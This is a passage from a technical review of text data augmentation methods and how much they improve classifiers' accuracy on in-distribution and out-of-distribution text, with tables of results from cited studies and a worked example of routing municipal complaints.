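| BERT | +1.13 | +1.23 | +0.82 | +0.78 | +0.61 |
| XLNet | +0.56 | +0.02 | +0.22 | −0.02 | −0.01 |
| RoBERTa | −0.14 | −0.04 | +0.02 | +0.27 | +0.03 |

Averages calculated from the paper's results for each dataset differ slightly but show the same pattern. The comparison's design favours augmentation, because two separately tuned methods had twice as many chances to find a good result as ordinary training. Doubling the number of settings tried for BERT on one sentiment dataset changed the benefit of augmentation by less than 0.2 points, so a larger search would probably not have increased the benefit much.

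Much of BERT's average gain also comes from one task, natural language inference. With 2,000 examples, round-trip translation raised its accuracy on that task from 62.5% to 66.5%. Without the task, BERT's average gains were all below one point. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the dataset contains misleading cues, such as the word "not", and that augmentation may spread them more evenly across the labels. If so, this is a rare case of generic augmentation weakening a spurious feature. But they did not test the explanation, and neither method helped RoBERTa on the same task with 500 or 1,000 examples.

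They also ran significance tests. The paper appears to state the null hypothesis backwards, but the results probably mean that augmentation brought no significant improvement in 43% of comparisons for BERT, 85% for XLNet and 87% for RoBERTa. For RoBERTa, training without augmentation was significantly better in 28% of comparisons.

### Does pretraining already supply the variety?

Longpre and colleagues hypothesize that augmentation and pretraining provide the same benefit. Altered copies add new words and sentence structures to the training data, but most of these already appear in a large pretraining corpus. XLNet and RoBERTa had more pretraining than BERT and gained less from augmentation.

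To check this, they collected film reviews that an LSTM classified correctly only with augmentation and RoBERTa classified correctly without it. These reviews tended to be eccentric, with descriptions such as "wishy-washy". A set of 100 contained 206 rare words that appeared nowhere else, whereas 100 random reviews contained an average of 116.

This fits the hypothesis but only weakly supports it, because an LSTM is likely to make more mistakes on reviews with rare words whether or not augmentation corrects them. A better test would compare the mistakes that augmentation corrected with those it left. If the corrected ones had more rare words, that would suggest that augmentation helps with unusual vocabulary in particular.

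Going from 500 to 1,000 labelled examples raised RoBERTa's average accuracy over the six datasets by 3.8 points, about as much as the 3.5 points BERT gained. RoBERTa therefore still had room to improve, so a lack of room doesn't explain why altered versions of existing examples didn't help it.

Later results fit the same pattern. In the large comparison by Cegin and colleagues, the choice of augmentation mattered less for RoBERTa, which was pretrained more thoroughly than BERT. Language model paraphrases did significantly better than contextual insertion in 29% of cases with fully fine-tuned BERT, but in only 13% with RoBERTa.

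If the hypothesis is right, augmentation should still help when it supplies relevant language that the pretraining text lacks. Longpre and colleagues suggest that one such case may be out-of-domain use, if pretraining included little text from the target domain. South African municipal slang might meet that condition, but British newspaper English would not. Longpre and colleagues also doubt that generic edits would be enough, since pretraining already covers that kind of variation.

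### Twelve methods and a harder task

Okimura, Reid and colleagues (2022), in *On the Impact of Data Augmentation on Downstream Performance*, tested twelve augmentation methods, ranging from misspellings and synonyms to round-trip translation and summaries. They trained BERT-large and GPT-2 on 10%, 50% and 100% of three datasets, one for sentiment and two for comparing pairs of sentences. They either mixed the altered texts with the originals or trained on the altered texts first and then the originals.

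With all of the data, only one of the 48 combinations of method, model and training order did better than ordinary training, by 0.04 points of F1. With 10% of the data, nine of the twelve methods helped BERT when the augmented examples were mixed with the originals, by at most 1.1 points. All twelve made GPT-2 worse in the same set-up, and EDA lowered its score by 3.4 points. Training on the originals last removed most of this damage, and seven methods then gave GPT-2 a small gain. No method helped consistently across models and amounts of data.

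Augmentation usually helps small training sets most, but on some tasks this pattern reverses. In *Random Text Perturbations Work, but not Always*, Wang (2022) trained three neural networks, without pretraining, to decide whether two questions have the same meaning. The table gives their average accuracy with and without random word edits.

| Language | Training pairs | Without edits | With edits |
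|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese | 5,000 | 59.6% | 58.9% |
| Chinese | 50,000 | 66.3% | 67.6% |
| Chinese | 238,766 | 73.8% | 75.9% |
| English | 10,000 | 65.4% | 63.4% |
| English | 100,000 | 72.5% | 72.3% |
| English | 260,000 | 77.2% | 77.9% |

Changing one word can turn a matching pair of questions into a mismatch, so many of the altered pairs are probably mislabeled. Wang suggests that a network needs many correctly labeled examples to compensate for the mislabeled ones. The gains on the large sets may also reflect longer training, since every network made three passes through its data and the augmented sets were larger.

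Chen, Tam and colleagues (2021), in *An Empirical Survey of Data Augmentation for Limited Data Learning in NLP*, checked directly whether labels were still correct after augmentation, though on only 25 examples per method and dataset. When a language model replaced words in sentence pairs for natural language inference, 24% of the labels became wrong. The same method caused no errors in long postings sorted by subject, where several passages usually indicate the same label. A traffic complaint that mentions its subject only once falls somewhere between these two cases.

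### A few dozen examples

Most of the results so far come from training sets of several hundred examples or more. Ng and colleagues tested SSMBA, their method of blanking out and refilling words, on much smaller training sets as well. They started with 25,000 reviews of baby clothes and repeatedly cut the set to a quarter of its size, until 24 reviews were left. SSMBA improved a convolutional network's OOD accuracy, measured on reviews of other kinds of clothing, at almost every size, including those below 100.

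These results may not fully apply to a builder with only 24 labels, for two reasons. Ng and colleagues tuned SSMBA on the same labelled validation reviews at every training-set size, so they used more labels than the training set contained. Their network also had no pretraining, while SSMBA used RoBERTa to refill the blanks, so the augmented examples may have passed some of RoBERTa's knowledge of English to the network. A classifier built on RoBERTa would already have that knowledge.

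Schindler and Ruz (2026), in *Geometric Filtering of LLM-Generated Samples for Few-Shot Text Classification*, compared texts written by a large language model with older augmentation methods, using 10, 25 and 50 real examples per label. Their classifiers were linear models trained on sentence vectors from a pretrained model. They showed the real examples to Gemini 3 Flash, asked for three times as many new texts as they needed, and kept those whose vectors were closest to real examples with the same label. In one version, the closest texts also counted more in training.

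| Added texts | Change in macro-F1 from no augmentation |
|---|---|
| New texts by Gemini, filtered and weighted | +1.97 points |
| New texts by Gemini, filtered | +1.75 points |
| Round trips through Spanish | −0.71 points |
| EDA | −0.79 points |
| Substitution with BERT | −0.90 points |
| Paraphrases by T5, an older language model | −0.99 points |

The table averages over seven datasets and all three training sizes, but the benefit of the new texts shrank quickly as the number of real examples grew. Schindler and Ruz compared the texts with SMOTE, which creates examples by interpolating between the vectors of real ones. The filtered and weighted texts beat SMOTE by 4.89 points with 10 examples per label, 2.17 with 25 and 0.76 with 50. They had no advantage over SMOTE in separate tests on datasets with 77 and 150 labels.

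The gains have been credited to the filter, but the new text itself may matter more. In a test on finding names of people and places in text, unfiltered examples added 8.40 points and filtered examples added 9.26, a difference that was not significant. The filter might also hurt under distribution shift, because it discards the texts that differ most from the training examples, and these could include the few that resemble texts from a new setting.

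Pecher, Cegin and colleagues (2026), in *Better as Generators Than Classifiers*, compared machine-written training examples with the same number of human-labelled ones. They had Llama-3 70B write examples in 11 languages for tasks such as sentiment and topic classification, with ten real examples in the prompt as a guide, then trained a multilingual pretrained model on one kind or the other. Up to about 100 examples, the two kinds worked about equally well. After that, accuracy kept rising with human-labelled texts but levelled off with machine-written ones. At 400 examples, the gap was up to 5 points in English and German and up to 10 in languages with less text available, such as Welsh and Swahili.

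Pecher and colleagues attribute the plateau to a lack of variety in the generated texts, but they did not prompt the model for more variety. According to the review *Advances in Pre-trained Language Models for Domain-Specific Text Classification* (2025), generated texts can almost replace real ones where labels involve little subjective judgement, but subjective tasks still need human annotators. Generated text should therefore help more with sorting complaints by subject than with judging how angry the writer is.

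### Consistency training on unlabelled text

A city that has labelled only a few hundred complaints may have thousands more in its archive. Consistency training uses these unlabelled texts by teaching the classifier to give a text and its altered copy the same answer. Each training step works as follows:

1. Take a labelled text and calculate the ordinary loss.
2. Take an unlabelled text and record the classifier's current probabilities for each label. Treat them as fixed targets.
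3. Alter the unlabelled text, for example by round-trip translation, and calculate the classifier's probabilities for the copy.
4. Calculate a second loss that is higher the further the copy's probabilities are from the targets.
5. Adjust the classifier to lower the weighted sum of both losses.

Chen and colleagues write the total loss as

CE(f(x_l), y) + λ · CE(f̂(x_u), f(α(x_u)))

where x_l is the labelled text, y its label, x_u the unlabelled text, α(x_u) its altered copy, and λ the weight of the second loss. f̂ is the same classifier as f, but held fixed. CE is the cross-entropy, −Σ p log q, where p is the target probability of each label and q is the classifier's probability.

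Suppose that the labels are "illegal parking", "pavement obstruction" and "signal fault". For the unlabelled text "A van is blocking my drive", the classifier gives probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. For the paraphrase "I can't get out because of a van", which is also unlabelled, it gives 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10. The second loss is 0.74. It falls to its minimum of 0.38 when the probabilities for the paraphrase match those for the original, so training makes the classifier more confident that the paraphrase is about illegal parking.

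The method also spreads the classifier's mistakes. If the classifier confidently labels "The robot at the corner has been dead since Friday" as a pavement obstruction, it learns to give the paraphrase the same wrong label. A common addition applies the second loss only when the classifier's confidence exceeds a threshold, but this doesn't catch confident errors. Another pushes the classifier towards confident predictions on unlabelled texts, and a third skips labelled examples that it already classifies easily.

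Chen and colleagues compared consistency training with ordinary augmentation, using BERT with 10 or 100 labelled texts per label. Consistency training also used 5,000 unlabelled texts per label. The table shows accuracy averaged over their four news and topic datasets.

| Method | 10 labelled texts per label | 100 labelled texts per label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 66.1% | 77.8% |
| Round trips of labelled texts | 65.6% | 78.4% |
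| Random replacement of unimportant words | 67.9% | 78.3% |
| Consistency training with round trips | 68.8% | 79.3% |
| Consistency training with synonyms | 61.5% | 78.9% |

Round trips worked better on unlabelled texts than on labelled ones at both sizes. However, with only 10 labelled texts per label, consistency training with synonyms did worse than ordinary training. These results are averages of three runs with wide confidence intervals, so small differences mean little. But going from 10 to 100 labelled texts per label added 11.7 points under ordinary training.

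### The price of a point of accuracy

We can use the studies to roughly compare the costs of labeling and augmentation if we assume a price for labels. If a worker earns $15 an hour and labels two texts a minute, each label costs 12.5 cents. Cegin and colleagues estimate that round-trip translation costs $3 for 15 copies of 100 texts per class, or at most 0.2 cents per copy.

The first four rows below use Longpre and colleagues' results on their four datasets of single texts, with 500 labelled examples and at most two augmented copies of each. The last two use Chen and colleagues' results on AG News, which has four labels, with 40 labelled examples before augmentation.

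| Starting point | What the builder adds | Gain | Cost | Cost per point |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 500 labels | Round trips | 1.1 points | Up to $2 | Under $2 |
| BERT, 500 labels | 500 more labels | 1.9 points | $62.50 | $34 |
| RoBERTa, 500 labels | Round trips | None | Up to $2 | – |
| RoBERTa, 500 labels | 500 more labels | 1.6 points | $62.50 | $39 |
| BERT, 40 labels | Consistency training on 20,000 texts | 3.3 points | Up to $40 | Up to $12 |
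| BERT, 40 labels | 360 more labels | 9.1 points | $45 | $5 |

For BERT with 500 labels, round-trip translation is a much cheaper way to gain a point of accuracy than adding labels. But switching to RoBERTa, without augmentation, raises accuracy from 86.9% to 90.2%, about what BERT reaches with 2,000 labels. After the switch, round-trip translation adds nothing, and of the options in the table, only adding labels still helps.

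With 40 labels, buying more labels is cheaper per point than consistency training, unless each label costs more than about 30 cents. A label could easily cost more than that if a doctor or lawyer has to read the texts. These figures leave out computing and staff time. Chen and colleagues' ordinary training runs took 20 minutes, while consistency training took two hours.

The gains in the table are all in-distribution. For a classifier that will be used on a different distribution, new labels have another advantage, because the builder can choose which texts to label. The South African municipality, for example, could spend its $62.50 on labeling 500 of its own complaints.

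## Gains on new topics and registers

In several experiments, researchers trained classifiers on one kind of text and tested them on another to measure how much augmentation raises accuracy without labeled texts from the new setting. The gains on unfamiliar text are mostly about one or two percentage points, and much of each gain tends to appear on familiar text as well.

### Reviews of other products

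Ng and colleagues tested SSMBA, their method of blanking out and refilling words, on four collections of reviews. Two came from Amazon, one covering ten product categories and the other four kinds of clothing. The third covered four groups of restaurants on Yelp, and the fourth had film reviews from two sources. They trained a separate model on each domain, tested it on every domain in the same collection, and repeated this with ten random seeds. The models were recurrent and convolutional networks without pretraining, and most training sets had 25,000 reviews. They chose SSMBA's settings by in-distribution validation accuracy, as anyone without labels from the new domain would have to.

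| Network | Training | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | No augmentation | 70.16% | 66.17% | 3.99 points |
| Recurrent | EDA | 67.56% | 63.55% | 4.01 points |
| Recurrent | Conditional BERT | 70.62% | 66.57% | 4.05 points |
| Recurrent | Round-trip translation | 70.64% | 66.53% | 4.11 points |
| Recurrent | SSMBA | 70.96% | 67.31% | 3.65 points |
| Convolutional | No augmentation | 71.68% | 67.63% | 4.05 points |
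| Convolutional | EDA | 69.13% | 65.65% | 3.48 points |
| Convolutional | Conditional BERT | 71.65% | 67.49% | 4.16 points |
| Convolutional | Round-trip translation | 71.77% | 67.89% | 3.88 points |
| Convolutional | SSMBA | 72.11% | 68.33% | 3.78 points |

(The paper prints 70.17% as the ID average for conditional BERT with the recurrent network, but its own figures for the four collections give 70.62%.)

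SSMBA had the best OOD accuracy with both networks. With the recurrent network, it added 1.14 points on OOD reviews and 0.80 on ID reviews, so the gap narrowed by only 0.34 points. With the convolutional network, the gains were 0.70 and 0.43. Round-trip translation added less than half a point of OOD accuracy with either network. EDA lowered both networks' accuracy on both kinds of data, yet with the convolutional network it had the smallest gap in the table, because it lowered ID accuracy more than OOD accuracy.

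SSMBA narrows the gap between ID and OOD accuracy mostly on the film reviews. If the film reviews are left out, SSMBA adds 1.13 points of OOD accuracy and 1.02 points of ID accuracy for the recurrent network, and 0.49 and 0.47 points for the convolutional one. On Amazon and Yelp, then, SSMBA mainly made the classifiers slightly more accurate on reviews in general. The gap on these datasets was also already small without SSMBA. The recurrent network lost only about three points when tested on another Amazon category and one point when tested on another group of restaurants.

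The shift is larger for the film reviews, where one source consists of excerpts averaging 11 tokens and the other of full reviews averaging 296. Networks trained without augmentation scored about 20 points lower when moved from one source to the other.

| Network | Training | ID accuracy | OOD accuracy | Robustness gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | No augmentation | 90.74% | 71.94% | 18.80 points |
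| Recurrent | EDA | 88.43% | 68.30% | 20.13 points |
| Recurrent | SSMBA | 89.61% | 73.20% | 16.41 points |
| Convolutional | No augmentation | 92.92% | 72.11% | 20.81 points |
| Convolutional | EDA | 91.22% | 74.20% | 17.02 points |
| Convolutional | SSMBA | 92.93% | 74.67% | 18.26 points |

On the film reviews, SSMBA raised OOD accuracy without raising ID accuracy, as a method that acts on the shift itself should. EDA also helped the convolutional network by 2.09 points but hurt the recurrent network by 3.64 points on the same reviews, which suggests that its effect depends heavily on details of training. SSMBA's OOD gains over ordinary training were statistically significant on the Amazon and Yelp reviews, but they hardly changed the gap between ID and OOD accuracy there. The gains did change the gap on the film reviews, but they were not statistically significant.

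### A pretrained model on new genres

Ng and colleagues also fine-tuned RoBERTa on natural language inference, using MNLI, a dataset of ten genres of written and spoken English. They trained on each of five genres in turn, with 80,000 examples, and tested on all ten. SSMBA raised out-of-domain accuracy from 80.61% to 82.44% and in-domain accuracy from 84.29% to 85.71%, so the gap between them fell from 3.68 points to 3.27.

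This is a surprisingly large gain for RoBERTa, which got almost nothing from augmentation in the experiments by Longpre and colleagues, even with only a few hundred training examples. Longer training on a larger set is unlikely to explain it, because EDA and round-trip translation also enlarged the training set but changed OOD accuracy by only −0.27 and +0.38 points, respectively. Refilling with a language model may help in a way that simpler edits do not, but these results come from one task, and other researchers would need to reproduce them.

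Results differed on ANLI, a second inference dataset, where four augmentation methods raised ID accuracy but none raised OOD accuracy. People wrote ANLI's examples in three rounds, each time trying to fool the strongest models available. Ng and colleagues treated each round as a domain. SSMBA raised ID accuracy from 42.54% to 48.46% but left OOD accuracy at 43.80%. EDA, conditional BERT and round-trip translation raised ID accuracy by three to four points and slightly lowered OOD accuracy.

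### Harder shifts

If a classifier's accuracy barely falls when the domain changes, augmentation has little room to improve it. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Out-of-distribution Robustness in NLP*, argue that most earlier tests had this problem. They also criticise GLUE-X, an out-of-distribution (OOD) benchmark by Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2023), for choosing datasets mainly by popularity. Their own benchmark, BOSS, covers five tasks, each with one large training dataset and three OOD test sets. They looked for test sets that came from different sources, had low similarity between the datasets' average sentence vectors, and caused a large fall in accuracy.

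For toxicity, they trained on Civil Comments, a collection of readers' comments on news sites. They rejected two candidate test sets as too similar to it, and another because the classifier still scored above 80% there. This procedure avoids easy tests but also favours datasets that would be hard for any classifier, and Calderon and colleagues showed that this difficulty alone can widen the gap.

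Yuan and colleagues tested EDA on T5, a pretrained model. They name the base version, but their scores for ordinary training match those they report elsewhere for the large version. For sentiment, the classifier labeled texts positive, neutral or negative.

| Task | Test set | Ordinary training | EDA | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | Amazon reviews (ID) | 90.94% | 91.66% | +0.72 |
| Sentiment | DynaSent, sentences chosen to mislead models | 47.38% | 46.39% | −0.99 |
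| Sentiment | SemEval, tweets | 49.90% | 48.02% | −1.88 |
| Sentiment | SST-5, film reviews | 75.16% | 75.82% | +0.66 |
| Inference | MNLI (ID) | 89.40% | 65.57% | −23.83 |
| Inference | ANLI, examples written to fool models | 36.19% | 34.50% | −1.69 |
| Inference | ContractNLI, legal contracts | 37.06% | 46.25% | +9.19 |
| Inference | WANLI, partly machine-written pairs | 63.32% | 46.40% | −16.92 |

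On sentiment, EDA slightly improved accuracy on Amazon reviews but lowered the average over the three OOD sets by 0.7 points. The two scores below 50% show how much harder these shifts are than a change of Amazon category. EDA's synonym swaps didn't change the style of the product reviews, so it isn't surprising that they did little for tweets.

The inference results look like they came from a failed training run. EDA lowered T5's ID accuracy by 24 points here, but lowered RoBERTa's by less than one point on the same dataset in Ng and colleagues' experiment. The rise on contracts is probably an accident. Two other models in the paper, neither fine-tuned on inference data, scored 46.29% on the contracts, which a model might get by giving nearly every example the same common label. EDA narrowed the average robustness gap on inference from 43.9 points to 23.2, almost entirely because ID accuracy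 fell.

The first version of the paper also lists toxicity scores for EDA, but all four are identical to those for ordinary training. Since EDA changes the training data, exact agreement on four test sets is almost certainly a copying error, so the row can't show whether EDA helps. The revised version, from October 2023, still concludes that none of the five methods it tested significantly improves on ordinary fine-tuning. In the first version, the only method that helped on more than half of the datasets was FreeLB, which slightly changes the word vectors during training but doesn't change the text.

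### How the two accuracies move together

A model that does better on familiar text usually does better on unfamiliar text too. Yuan and colleagues compared ID and OOD accuracy across models of different capacity and at different stages of training, and found three common patterns:

- OOD accuracy rises in a straight line with ID accuracy.
- OOD accuracy rises slowly at first, then much faster after a turning point.
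- OOD accuracy falls at first and then rises, mostly on inference tasks.

The researchers explain the second and third patterns by the order in which a model learns. It first picks up shortcuts that work on the training data. In inference, for example, a hypothesis that shares many words with the premise often follows from it. The model learns enough about the task to do better on other data only later, or with more capacity. One pair of datasets fitted none of the patterns. Models that were more accurate on Civil Comments were less accurate on versions of those comments that the researchers had altered to mislead classifiers.

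The straight-line pattern makes small reductions in the gap difficult to interpret. Suppose, using an invented slope, that each extra point on familiar reviews comes with 1.4 extra points on unfamiliar ones among models trained without augmentation. A recurrent network that gained 0.80 points of ID accuracy should then gain 1.12 points of OOD accuracy. With SSMBA it gained 1.14, so higher ID accuracy could explain almost all of the OOD gain, and therefore the narrower gap. A stricter test would compare the augmented network with an unaugmented one of equal ID accuracy, such as one trained on more real reviews. Ng and colleagues did not make this comparison, so even the small narrowing they found may come from having a better model overall.

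### News from another publisher

The experiments above mostly started from tens of thousands of labelled texts. Guo and colleagues tested a case closer to augmentation's original aim, with 500 labelled news articles and a small pretrained classifier. They trained on one of three news datasets, two of them Chinese and one from the BBC, and tested on another without further training. They scored only politics and sport, the two subjects all three datasets share. When the languages differed, they machine-translated the test articles, so some of the shift came from translation.

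| Trained on → tested on | No augmentation | EDA with word vectors | Selection by word role |
|---|---|---|---|
| FD → TH (both Chinese) | 75.62% | 76.54% | 75.31% |
| TH → FD (both Chinese) | 38.50% | 39.93% | 46.68% |
| FD → BBC | 74.25% | 77.24% | 82.66% |
| BBC → FD | 34.12% | 38.38% | 41.44% |
| TH → BBC | 45.53% | 46.34% | 52.03% |
| BBC → TH | 70.86% | 69.81% | 74.57% |
| Average | 56.48% | 58.04% | 62.12% |

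EDA with substitutes from word vectors added 1.6 points on average and helped in five of the six pairs. Guo and colleagues' own method, which edits words according to how they relate to the label, added 5.6. In a separate experiment with 500 BBC articles, which gives a rough idea of the ID gains, EDA raised accuracy from 95.07% to 95.96% and the selective method raised it to 96.86%. When classifiers trained on BBC articles were tested on the two Chinese datasets, the selective method added 5.5 points on average, about three times its ID gain. But ID accuracy was already above 95% without augmentation, so the ID gain could hardly have been as large.

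The selective method may do well here because some of its copies keep little except words that clearly belong to the subject. These copies drop the names, set phrases and other habits of one publisher, which a new publisher is unlikely to share. Words for politics and sport vary less between newspapers. The copies would probably help much less if the subject words themselves changed, as when "van" becomes "bakkie", because they are built around the old words.

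### Training on text from large language models

A large language model can write in many registers, so it might add variety that synonym swaps lack. The main difficulty under distribution shift is the direction of augmentation, but a survey described in *CIEGAD* (2025) found that most methods using these models do not account for direction or for how well the generated texts match real ones.

After comparing prompts on in-distribution and out-of-distribution data, Cegin and colleagues recommend choosing the examples in a prompt at random by default. However, their experiment did not measure how much robustness the generated texts added.

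Toxicity filters would be a good test of whether augmentation helps on new topics and registers, since people who post abuse vary their wording and the filters are often used in new communities. But the toxicity row in BOSS is unusable, and the more informative results for these filters come from rewriting the comments they receive without changing their training data.

### Rewriting the incoming text

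Augmentation normally alters the training set so that the classifier can cope with unfamiliar text. The reverse is also possible. Test-time augmentation leaves the classifier as it is and alters each text that arrives:

1. Make several altered copies of the incoming text.
2. Run the original and the copies through the classifier.
3. Average the probabilities for each label, or take a vote, and return the winner.

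Suppose a classifier trained on letters receives "lights r out AGAIN" and gives "signal fault" a probability of 0.40 and "pavement obstruction" 0.45. A program rewrites the message four times, for example as "The traffic lights have stopped working again". If the classifier gives "signal fault" 0.80, 0.70, 0.75 and 0.60 on the four rewrites, the average over all five texts is 0.65, so the complaint is routed correctly.

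O'Brien, Ng and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Black-box Robustness with In-Context Rewriting*, tested this with four copies per text. They used a language model with 7 billion parameters to make the copies, either by paraphrasing the text or by in-context rewriting, which makes the text resemble 16 unlabelled examples from the training set. The sentiment and toxicity datasets came from BOSS. For news, they had a language model turn each article in the AG News test set into a social media post. Each post is paired with its original article, so the difference between the scores on the two versions isolates the effect of style, at least as a language model imitates it.

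The table shows BERT's accuracy. The OOD figures for sentiment and toxicity are averages over three test sets.

| Copies made by | Sentiment ID | Sentiment OOD | Toxicity ID | Toxicity OOD | News ID | News as posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.38% | 52.05% | 88.46% | 53.88% | 94.43% | 88.57% |
| Word substitution | 89.96% | 51.44% | 89.90% | 52.70% | 94.86% | 88.77% |
| Round trips through German | 89.05% | 52.41% | 89.64% | 62.11% | 93.92% | 88.53% |
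| Paraphrasing | 90.54% | 55.24% | 90.58% | 64.67% | 93.72% | 88.97% |
| In-context rewriting | 90.85% | 57.17% | 91.45% | 61.06% | 93.53% | 89.72% |

In-context rewriting added 5.1 points to OOD accuracy on sentiment and only half a point to ID accuracy, so most of this gain is specific to the shift. OOD accuracy was still nearly 34 points below ID accuracy. Word substitution lowered the OOD averages for both sentiment and toxicity.

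BERT's accuracy fell by 5.9 points when news was changed into posts. In-context rewriting recovered 1.2 of these points, about a fifth, but lowered accuracy on the original news by 0.9. For T5, it raised accuracy on the posts by 1.3 points and lowered it on the news by 2.9. If a classifier still received mostly text like the original news, rewriting every input would lower its overall accuracy.

On toxicity, BERT's accuracy on unfamiliar comments was 53.88%, not much better than chance, and paraphrasing raised it by almost 11 percentage points. O'Brien and colleagues broke down the changed predictions for in-context rewriting and found that the filter wrongly flagged fewer non-toxic comments but got no better at catching toxic ones. This may be because the language model tones down insults when it rewrites them. The rise in overall accuracy is therefore misleading for a filter whose main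 job is to catch abuse.

Calling a language model for every incoming text is also expensive. O'Brien and colleagues tried rewriting only the texts that left the classifier unsure, measured by the entropy of its probabilities:

H = −Σ p log p

For three labels with probabilities of 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02, the entropy H is 0.38. For 0.50, 0.40 and 0.10, it is 0.94. A program rewrites the text only if H reaches a threshold, which the builder can set using in-distribution data. On sentiment, this rule rewrote 57% of the out-of-distribution texts and kept 4.3 points of the 5.1-point gain. In a separate test, most of the benefit came from the first two copies, so a builder could also save computation by making half as many.

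Rewriting at test time can in principle correct an error that label-preserving copies of the British complaints cannot. A language model trained on South African English could turn "The robot at the corner has been dead since Friday" into a sentence about a traffic light, which the British classifier would classify correctly. The language model supplies the outside information needed to correct for concept shift. But the entropy rule might skip this complaint, because the classifier has learned the British meaning of "robot" and may be confident in its wrong label.

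### Asking a language model for the label

A language model that reads every text to rewrite it could instead label the text directly. O'Brien and colleagues tested this with their rewriting model. Its OOD accuracy was 50.63% on sentiment and 80.50% on the news posts, worse than BERT with in-context rewriting in both cases. On toxicity it scored 71.76%, the best OOD result in the study, but only 76.32% on ordinary Civil Comments, 15 points below BERT with rewriting.

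Larger models did better in Yuan and colleagues' comparison on BOSS. The OOD columns show the average over each task's three test sets.

| System | Sentiment ID | Sentiment OOD | Inference ID | Inference OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| T5, fine-tuned | 90.94% | 57.48% | 89.40% | 45.52% |
| T5 with 3 billion parameters, fine-tuned | 90.63% | 58.72% | 90.64% | 51.90% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, no examples | 85.63% | 73.28% | 68.78% | 48.87% |
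| text-davinci-003, with examples in the prompt | 84.60% | 73.66% | 71.21% | 53.18% |

On sentiment, GPT-3.5 Turbo was 5 points worse than the fine-tuned T5 on Amazon reviews but 16 points better on the unfamiliar sets. No augmentation method in this section gained nearly as much on sentiment. Without examples, LLaMA-7B, a much weaker model, averaged only 46% on the same sets, so the advantage depends on how good the language model is.

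The labels "ID" and "OOD" fit a large language model badly, since nobody trained it specifically on Amazon ratings, and it may have seen the test sets during pretraining. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge this and add that a later date is the only shift they could be certain of for such a model. *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024) assumes that its test data are OOD for the models it covers. The problem has grown since, yet *Robustness in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, still presents BOSS as a notable OOD benchmark, although its datasets have been public for years.

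Both OpenAI models in the table are several generations old. Current models are far more capable, so the scores above probably understate how well a language model can label unfamiliar text today, and a fine-tuned classifier's lead on familiar text has probably shrunk. The small classifier's main remaining advantages are cost and speed, and the city can also run it on its own computers. A builder who can afford a strong language model should test it on the new texts before working on augmentation. If the model does well, it can also label a sample of local complaints to train the small classifier, although someone should check those labels.

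### Deliberate word changes and natural change

Researchers often test robustness by altering the test texts, for example by replacing words with synonyms, and counting how many predictions change. These tests need no new labelled data. A classifier trained with word-swap augmentation should do well on them, since it has been trained on the same kind of change, but this doesn't show that it will be accurate on a new topic or register.

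In *Generalized but not Robust?*, Gokhale, Mishra and colleagues (2022) measured both. For natural language inference, they trained RoBERTa on pairs of sentences based on image captions. For question answering, where a model picks out the answer in a passage, they trained BERT on questions people typed into a search engine. They compared EDA with adding real data from other sources and with filtering out the easiest 90% of the training examples. The last column averages accuracy over six ways of altering the ID test texts.

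| Task | Training | ID | OOD | Altered ID texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inference | Ordinary | 89.6% | 61.74% | 79.65% |
| Inference | EDA | 87.2% | 63.14% | 79.97% |
| Inference | A second real dataset | 87.8% | 63.30% | 80.00% |
| Inference | Only the hardest 10% | 62.6% | 65.75% | 64.25% |
| Questions | Ordinary | 63.76% | 32.91% | 59.54% |
| Questions | EDA | 63.84% | 32.35% | 60.50% |
| Questions | Five more real datasets | 65.07% | 42.69% | 60.98% |
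| Questions | Only the hardest 10% | 49.56% | 21.38% | 47.38% |

On question answering, EDA made the model more resistant to altered wording but slightly less accurate on new domains. Filtering the inference data raised out-of-distribution accuracy by 4 points but lowered accuracy on altered texts by 15. Neither measure can therefore replace the other. Adding five real datasets raised out-of-distribution accuracy on question answering by almost 10 points but accuracy on altered questions by only 1.4, so a test based on word changes would have missed most of the benefit.

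The resistance EDA provides is also narrow. On inference, EDA raised accuracy by 3.2 points when the test texts contained WordNet synonyms, which EDA uses, but lowered it by 3.6 points when they contained misspellings. A classifier trained on letters and used on text messages is more likely to have trouble with misspellings than with synonyms.

EDA raised the inference model's OOD average by 1.4 points, but nearly all of the gain came from HANS, a set of sentences built from templates. HANS tests whether a model assumes that one sentence follows from another because the two share words. Replacing or deleting words in the training pairs reduces that overlap, so EDA may have weakened this shortcut. The changes on the other seven OOD measures almost cancelled out. Because HANS targets a known weakness, a gain on it is little evidence that the model handles new subjects or styles better.

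Gokhale and colleagues report a positive correlation between OOD accuracy and resistance to deliberate changes. They found it by training on increasingly large shares of one dataset of handwritten digit images. Adding real examples improved both measures, which is enough to produce the correlation. This result gives no reason to think that training a text classifier to ignore word swaps will prepare it for a new register.

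## Gains as vocabulary changes over time

Developers moving a classifier to a new topic or register can usually look at some of the new texts first. They can't do this for a classifier that stays in use for years, because it will have to classify texts that haven't been written yet. In a benchmark of two text classifiers, accuracy fell by eight or nine points on texts from later years. Researchers have tried several remedies for such losses, but they have rarely tried word substitution or paraphrase.

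### New words, new meanings and new labels

Suppose a city trains its complaint classifier on letters from 2012 to 2015 and still uses it ten years later. Some complaints now contain words that were rare in 2015, such as "e-scooter". "An e-scooter is blocking the pavement" should still be labelled "pavement obstruction", so this is covariate shift. Substitution can help by replacing "bike" with "e-scooter" in the old complaints, but only if the word vectors used to choose substitutes come from text that contains "e-scooter". Language models have a similar limit because they rely on their training data and prompt for new vocabulary. *Parallel Universes for Temporal Evaluation and Knowledge Updating in LLMs* (2026) lists new words, names and recent facts among the things language models handle worse as time passes.

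Words can take on new meanings over time. A headline about a tablet was probably about health in 2005, but by 2012 it was more likely to be about technology. Replacing "tablet" with "pill" in the older headlines adds examples of the old meaning but none of the new one.

Sometimes the link between a topic and its label changes even though the words keep their meaning. In *Wild-Time*, Yao, Choi and colleagues (2022) describe how research papers on attacks against neural networks first belonged mainly to computer security but gradually became more common in machine learning. Changing "attack" to "assault" in an old title keeps the label "security", so it strengthens a link that is becoming outdated. Of these three effects, substitution can therefore help only with the arrival of new words, and only if the substitutes come from a recent enough source.

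### Later headlines and paper titles

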